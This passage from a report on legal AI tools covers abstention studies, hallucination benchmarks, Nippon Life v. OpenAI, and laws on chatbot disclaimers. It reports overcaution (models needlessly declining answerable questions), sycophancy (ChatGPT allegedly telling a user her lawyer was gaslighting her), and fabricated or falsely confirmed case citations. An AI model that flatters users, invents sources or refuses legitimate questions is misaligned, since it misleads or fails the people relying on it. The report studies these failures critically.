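When the ten passages were random, the models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time. When a search had picked passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer, the rate fell to between 74% and 77% for three of the four search methods. The second test is more realistic, since a legal tool that fails to find the right page usually finds a similar one. The models also did not attempt 19 to 30% of the questions when the supporting passage was present.

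Franzone and colleagues used the labels to train reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give higher-scoring ones. The training data paired responses to the same question, with abstention marked as better when the supporting passage was missing and an attempt marked as better when it was present. Before training, a small model called Ministral-8B chose the better response 59% of the time, slightly more often than guessing would. The most successful training raised this to 85%.

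Most of the improvement came from correcting an unexpected difference in length between responses. Refusals averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the unsupported answers they competed with averaged about 104, so length gave the model a misleading clue. Training on the original legal pairs added less than 3 percentage points, compared with over 22 after the researchers rewrote the responses to similar lengths. They rewrote the test responses too, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the style of the rewritten text. But on a separate test covering general topics, it preferred a correct refusal in 78% of unanswerable cases, up from 30%.

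Franzone and colleagues did not compare this training with an abstention instruction, so it is still unknown whether the training works better. They measured how well a model judges other models' answers, but did not test whether the trained models write better answers themselves. A direct comparison would give the same chatbot the instruction, the training or both, then count unsupported answers and needless refusals.

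Instructing a model to abstain has, on its own, produced mixed results both with and without legal sources. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, a 2024 study of short factual questions, found that an abstention instruction generally made the answers models gave more accurate but reduced the share of all questions they got right. SaulLM, a model built for law, declined 86% of the questions in one such test. Without encouragement to abstain, models of that period rarely did. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reported that GPT-4 never declined when asked whether particular court cases existed.

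### Whether more abstention means fewer errors

Newer models still tend to choose an answer when none is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage omits the description of what the earlier court decided, and the model has to pick the missing description from a list. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of 5,314 questions, replaced the right description with one from another case.

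Six ordinary language models, mostly small and cheap ones, chose a wrong description for between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those 1,670 questions. The models could abstain, but the prompt didn't include an instruction to do so when unsure, so the result shows only that offering the option is not enough.

Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong description in only 30% of the questions that had no right one. But it chose "none" in 26% of the questions that had a right description, compared with 4% for Gemini.

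Jev's extra caution did little to reduce wrong answers. The published rates imply that Jev chose a wrong description in about 18% of all 5,314 questions, compared with about 19% for Gemini. Jev needlessly declined about 950 questions and Gemini about 150. Jev made fewer mistakes than Gemini when the right answer was missing, but more when it was available.

Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if another decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%. However, the share of questions sent to a person even though the right answer was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The extra checking seems worthwhile for a law firm, but less so for a self-represented litigant.

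Commercial tools for lawyers showed the same weak link between caution and accuracy in 2024. In *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), law specialists graded answers to 202 legal questions by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

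| Tool in spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | Almost half |

Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers more than three times as often as Lexis+ AI, but misled users about as often. Its full answers were much less reliable. Magesh and colleagues attribute its low response rate to the fact that it searched only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, while the other two tools could search cases and statutes. A narrow set of sources makes a tool decline more often, but doesn't help it detect which of its remaining answers are wrong.

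The three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", roughly the opposite of an abstention instruction. The comparison doesn't show how a chatbot told to be cautious would have done. The vendors also kept their prompts secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tools' behaviour came from instructions.

### Later tests of research tools

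These products have changed since 2024, and no comparable public results exist for their current versions. The most useful later product evaluation is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the tools' answers to about 200 questions from American law firms. Accuracy scores ranged from 78% to 81%, with ChatGPT at 80%. All four beat a group of lawyers working without AI.

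Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the report. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Vendors with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

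The tools rarely reported that they lacked the right documents. Midpage and ChatGPT did so 8 times each and Alexi twice, so almost all the lost accuracy must have come from questions they tried to answer. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment, then answered from its own knowledge anyway. Franzone and colleagues would label that an attempt. Vals AI sometimes gave it partial credit, which is reasonable if the content was right but does little to encourage abstention.

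The law firms wrote clear questions and specified which jurisdiction to search, so the evaluation hardly tested how the tools handle missing facts or users' false beliefs about the law. Lou and Shin worry most about false beliefs, because a model may base its answer on the user's mistaken premise. If our tenant asks how best to use her 30 days, the mistaken 30-day figure is already in her question. Telling the model to decline when unsure may not help, because the question looks answerable.

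The evidence is mixed on how well legal AI tools handle questions with false premises. Magesh and colleagues found that the commercial tools did best on these questions, but tested only 22 of them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports high hallucination rates for eight systems built by researchers when experts wrote the false-premise questions. These systems used older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, to answer questions on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law.

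Across all question types in the main test, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The exact rates may be unreliable because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For the best system on civil law, the paper reports that 8.3% of answers contained any such claim but 16.6% contained a contradicted one, which is impossible under its own definitions.

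### When the law itself is unsettled

None of these studies directly tested whether an instruction helps a model recognise unsettled law. Afane and colleagues deliberately studied gaps in the facts, not disagreements about what a rule means. Magesh and colleagues included questions on which federal appeals courts disagree, but they graded the answers' accuracy and did not vary the instructions.

The closest evidence is Hintsanen's small, non-legal test of contradictory sources, in which an instruction stopped two of the three models from choosing a side. The test supplied both sources, but a legal tool would first have to find both lines of cases. If it found only one, the law would look settled.

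It would also have to determine whether the disagreement is real. Conflicting decisions from two appeals courts of equal rank can leave a question open, but a trial court usually can't do so by contradicting its own appeals court. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were poor at this. Westlaw's tool produced a false statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

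A tool can also express unfounded uncertainty. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender says that, if asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support this. This is one lawyer's account, so it can't show how often such errors happen. But it shows why a cautious tone is weak evidence that a tool's account of the law is correct, since a lawyer had to read the case to find the error.

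A tool that correctly recognises unsettled law should not always decline to answer. If courts disagreed about whether our tenant's filing period began on Monday or Tuesday, "I can't determine your deadline" would be accurate, but it would help her more to explain the disagreement and give the earlier possible deadline, because filing by then would be on time under either rule.

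## Nippon Life v. OpenAI and disclaimers as a legal defence

Companies display notices partly because they hope courts will hold users responsible for what they do with a chatbot's answers. Nippon Life v. OpenAI, a pending case in Chicago, is among the first to test whether courts will do so for legal advice. The plaintiff is an insurer, not a user, and the user whose conduct led to the case already had a lawyer's advice.

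### The settlement and the question about gaslighting

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court. No court has tested its allegations about what Graciela Dela Torre asked ChatGPT.

Dela Torre had received disability benefits from Nippon, through her employer's policy, for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she was no longer disabled, and she sued. They settled on 2 January 2024. She received a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which barred her from bringing the same claim again.

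A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. The lawyer replied on 7 January 2025 that there were no such errors, that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon, she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT allegedly answered that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and on 22 January filed her own motion to reopen the case.

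Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted the motion. In it, she argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only later. The judge denied the motion three weeks after she filed it, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

By then she had filed a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 30 more motions, notices and other papers in the first case. In the second, it counts 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof, with one document on both lists. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000.

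Nippon infers from the papers' phrasing, layout and small icons, such as a pair of scales, that ChatGPT wrote them. This is suggestive but not proof. A citation to a federal case, *Carr v. Gateway*, is better evidence. Nippon found no such case at that citation, and when it asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT responded that it was familiar with it and gave the same year and volume. A user who followed the "Check important info" notice by asking ChatGPT again could have received the same false confirmation.

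### Advice from a lawyer did not stop her

Dela Torre had already consulted a lawyer, as a referral notice would have advised. Her lawyer knew the case, answered within four days and gave advice that the judge's ruling later confirmed. She allegedly used the chatbot to check that advice, which is the reverse of what disclaimers recommend.

An abstention instruction might not have helped either. "Is my lawyer gaslighting me?" does not look like a legal question, so a model instructed to abstain when it lacks a legal source could still answer it. A better answer would have explained that a dismissal with prejudice usually ends a case, and that one letter can't show whether its writer is manipulative. It could then have suggested asking a second lawyer if she still had doubts.

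People sometimes have good reason to question their lawyers, and a chatbot can help, but relying on one is risky because chatbots tend to agree with the person asking. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, the lawyer Bryan Rotella cites a study in which 11 AI systems endorsed people's choices about 50% more often than humans did. Rotella also describes a chief executive who wanted to avoid a payout of up to $250 million. His lawyers warned him that his plan would lead to lawsuits, but a chatbot gave him step-by-step instructions, and a Delaware court later ruled that he had breached the contract.

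We can't tell from these two striking cases how often people overrule their lawyers this way, but they show that lack of access to a lawyer is not always the problem.

### Three claims and OpenAI's answer

Nippon makes three claims under Illinois law. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them in May 2026.

| Claim | Nippon's argument | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement through the chats and induced Dela Torre to break it | ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that this claim requires |
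| Abuse of process | ChatGPT helped her use court papers to harass Nippon | ChatGPT lacks the required knowledge and intent, and she was responsible for her own arguments |
| Unlicensed practice of law | ChatGPT gave advice, did research and drafted papers without a licence | ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill |

OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The company called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice" and pointed out that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice.

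Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal usefulness while describing it as a program that predicts words. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without understanding the law, as a book of legal forms is. OpenAI's bigger difficulty is that Nippon is suing the company rather than the chatbot. In its reply, Nippon argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and showed intent through the way it trained the model.

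Nippon still has to connect OpenAI to this settlement. It alleges that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's conversations because OpenAI monitors chats. But using software to scan chats for abuse does not show that any employee knew she had signed a release.

The timing also weakens the claim that ChatGPT induced the breach. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre had already told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement when she asked ChatGPT about it. Nippon argues more plausibly that a person with no legal training and injured hands could not have filed so many papers without ChatGPT.

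Nippon bases its third claim on a nineteenth-century Illinois statute that bars unlicensed people from practising law. Kalish points out that a 1917 statute specifically bars corporations from providing legal services, which seems a better fit, but Nippon did not use it. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

### What the terms can do for OpenAI

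OpenAI's October 2025 ban on seeking tailored legal advice without a licensed professional restricts users but does not commit OpenAI to making ChatGPT decline such requests. OpenAI said at the time that the model's behaviour had not changed, and Bloomberg Government describes the update as mostly a change in wording.

The clause probably protects OpenAI most against malpractice claims from users, because it makes it harder for them to show that OpenAI agreed to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts, one of the lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed, thought that OpenAI could even countersue a user for breaking the terms. A self-represented litigant who lost a case because of ChatGPT's advice might then face a claim from OpenAI as well. Roberts was unsure, though, whether the new wording would work as a defence.

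The terms do less against a claim of unauthorized practice. The Illinois statute covers people who practise law without a licence or hold themselves out as providing legal services. A "this is not a lawyer" notice helps with the second part. The first depends on what the provider did, and the Illinois Supreme Court's definition of practising law includes preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients". OpenAI can argue that its users are not clients, and its terms support that argument, but they don't change who or what wrote the motion.

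Earlier disputes about legal products give OpenAI some support. According to Bloomberg Government, South Carolina's highest court cleared LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents, in 2014 because it was helping customers complete forms with their own information. ChatGPT allegedly went further by composing the grounds for Dela Torre to challenge her settlement.

OpenAI's terms may limit claims by users, but Nippon never agreed to them. OpenAI can cite the terms as evidence that it didn't intend people to rely on ChatGPT, but it can't hold Nippon to a promise that only Dela Torre made. Nor could it hold a tenant to the terms if the tenant's landlord had acted on a chatbot's wrong advice.

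Nippon uses OpenAI's terms against the company, arguing that OpenAI knew people were getting legal help from ChatGPT but did not prohibit this in its terms until October 2025, after most of the events in the complaint. If the October update was mainly a rewording, as Bloomberg Government reports, this argument is weak. The argument also gives companies a reason not to write clearer notices if they expect opponents to treat them as admissions.

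### An airline that had to answer for its chatbot

Giving correct information elsewhere may do little to help a company whose chatbot gets something wrong, as a Canadian case shows. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it also linked to a page where the airline explained that it did not give the reduction for completed travel.

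Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the passenger could have found the correct rule by following the link. It also denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not, and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

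That reasoning makes it harder for a provider to argue that the user should have checked, since even a link to the correct rule did not make the customer responsible.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, however, and other courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada referred to its contract terms without giving the tribunal the relevant part, so the case doesn't settle whether a prominent disclaimer beside the answer would have changed the outcome. The airline was also describing its own fares to its own customer, whereas OpenAI has no special knowledge of Illinois court procedure and Nippon never relied on ChatGPT's answers. A court's chatbot that misstates the court's filing rules would be closer to *Moffatt*, although public bodies often have legal immunities that airlines lack.

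### Opposite rules about notices in Texas and New York

Since 1999, Texas has used the presence of a notice to determine whether legal software counts as practising law. A New York bill would stop chatbot companies from using a notice to escape liability, but its sponsors narrowed it sharply in May 2026.

| | Texas law | New York bill, April 2025 | New York bill, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Publishing or selling legal software, forms and books | Letting a chatbot give substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
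| Effect of a notice | Exempts the product from the definition of practising law | A notice that the chatbot is not human does not remove liability | A notice that the chatbot is not human does not remove liability |
| Private lawsuits under the bill | – | Yes, for actual damages | No; the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

The Texas exemption is Government Code section 81.101(c), reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition*. It requires a conspicuous statement that the product is no substitute for an attorney's advice. According to an analysis held by the Legislative Reference Library of Texas, the bill originally required a statement that nobody licensed in Texas had prepared the product instead. Supporters of the bill argued that bans on self-help materials restrict speech.

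ChatGPT's usual notice probably would not qualify, because it doesn't mention an attorney. A sentence in the terms of use might have the right content, but it is hardly conspicuous. It is also unclear whether a law written for wills software covers a chatbot that composes advice for one person's case. Even if it does, the exemption only changes the definition of practising law, so it would not block a claim for interference with a contract, like Nippon's.

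New York's original bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covered more than chatbots that pretend to be lawyers. It applied to any "substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed person could lawfully give. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, presented it more narrowly, as a rule against impersonation. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she argued that a chatbot that invents a professional licence should meet the same standard as a person who does.

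The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* objected that the bill would make companies liable even if their chatbots never claimed a licence and openly disclosed that they were AI. It asked the legislature to target only impersonation. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) called the original bill vague and warned that courts would have to guess where information ended and unlicensed practice began.

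The New York State Senate's amended text makes most of the changes the critics wanted, but it also removes most of the bill's effect on wrong answers. If a chatbot tells our tenant that she has 30 days to respond and never poses as a lawyer, the amended bill does not apply. It may not cover Nippon's allegations either, which concern advice and drafting. It also drops the provision for private lawsuits, which Gonzalez had described as a right to seek damages.

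New York's rule on disclaimers bars a company from escaping liability by telling users that its chatbot is not human, but it does not mention notices that the chatbot is not a lawyer. Such a notice might therefore still help a company, as evidence that the chatbot did not impersonate a lawyer.

The bill is not law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. The legislature adjourned that week, and the bill is not among the AI measures listed in MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. The two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless lawmakers return to it in the last weeks of the year.

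### A notice as the price of protection

Rotella proposes that Congress offer AI companies a bargain similar to the Texas one. A company would get some protection from lawsuits if its chatbot displayed a prominent notice before each conversation saying that it is not a licensed professional and that people should not rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. Compliance would cost companies little, and people could still ask whatever they liked.

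Rotella's own examples give little support for the proposed notice. Dela Torre and the chief executive both knew the difference between a chatbot and a lawyer, because each had just heard from a lawyer and preferred the chatbot's answer. The article's evidence shows that chatbots flatter people and that people like it, which is concerning but doesn't show that the notice would help. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about this flattery, people thought a little less of the chatbot but were not significantly less influenced by it.

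Those who think a notice should never remove the company's liability argue that the company can test and change the model, while users often can't tell a good answer from a bad one and outsiders such as Nippon never see the notice. They also argue that if a notice were enough to end liability, the company would have less reason to fix errors it already knew about.

That argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't rest on evidence about users either. Gonzalez argues from how human impostors are treated, and the Business Council from fairness to companies that disclose what their products are. Neither cites a test of what people do after reading a notice. The available experiments, including the Princeton one, give little support to a law that treats a general notice as adequate protection for the public. They also can't show that liability would protect people better, because they didn't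 vary who was liable for mistakes.

### What liability could do to access

Nippon seeks $10 million in punitive damages and, most drastically, an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Depending on the order's wording, OpenAI might make ChatGPT refuse many legal questions from people in the state. Some of those people have no lawyer to ask, and others would try another chatbot.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a provider that pays for every harm and earns nothing from the help it gives may withdraw a tool that does more good than harm. About 46% of sessions with Nevada's tool were helpful and 1% were potentially harmful. If each helpful session were worth $100 to the user and each potentially harmful one did $2,000 of damage, 10,000 sessions with a free tool that performed as well would produce about $460,000 of benefit and $200,000 of harm. A provider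 liable for all of the harm would save $200,000 by closing the tool, while the public would lose a net $260,000.

If each harmful session instead did $10,000 of damage, the harm would be $1 million and closing the tool would be right, but a provider shielded by a notice would have no financial reason to close it. The damage per harmful session depends on the kind of case, and nobody has good figures for it.

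The burden might also fall on the wrong organisation. Both versions of the New York bill cover whoever deploys a chatbot and exclude outside developers that license their technology to the deployer. A legal aid charity that put a licensed model on its website could be liable while the company that built the model was not. The first version expressly included government entities, which would have covered New York City's own MyCity chatbot, but the amended definition omits those words.

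A rule based on reasonable care would avoid some of these problems. A court would consider what the provider tested, which errors it knew about and how quickly it corrected them. A rule that required only a notice would treat Alaska, which delayed its probate chatbot to fix mistakes, the same as New York City, which kept its chatbot online after reporters had published a list of its errors. Under a reasonable-care rule, Alaska would be in a much better position.
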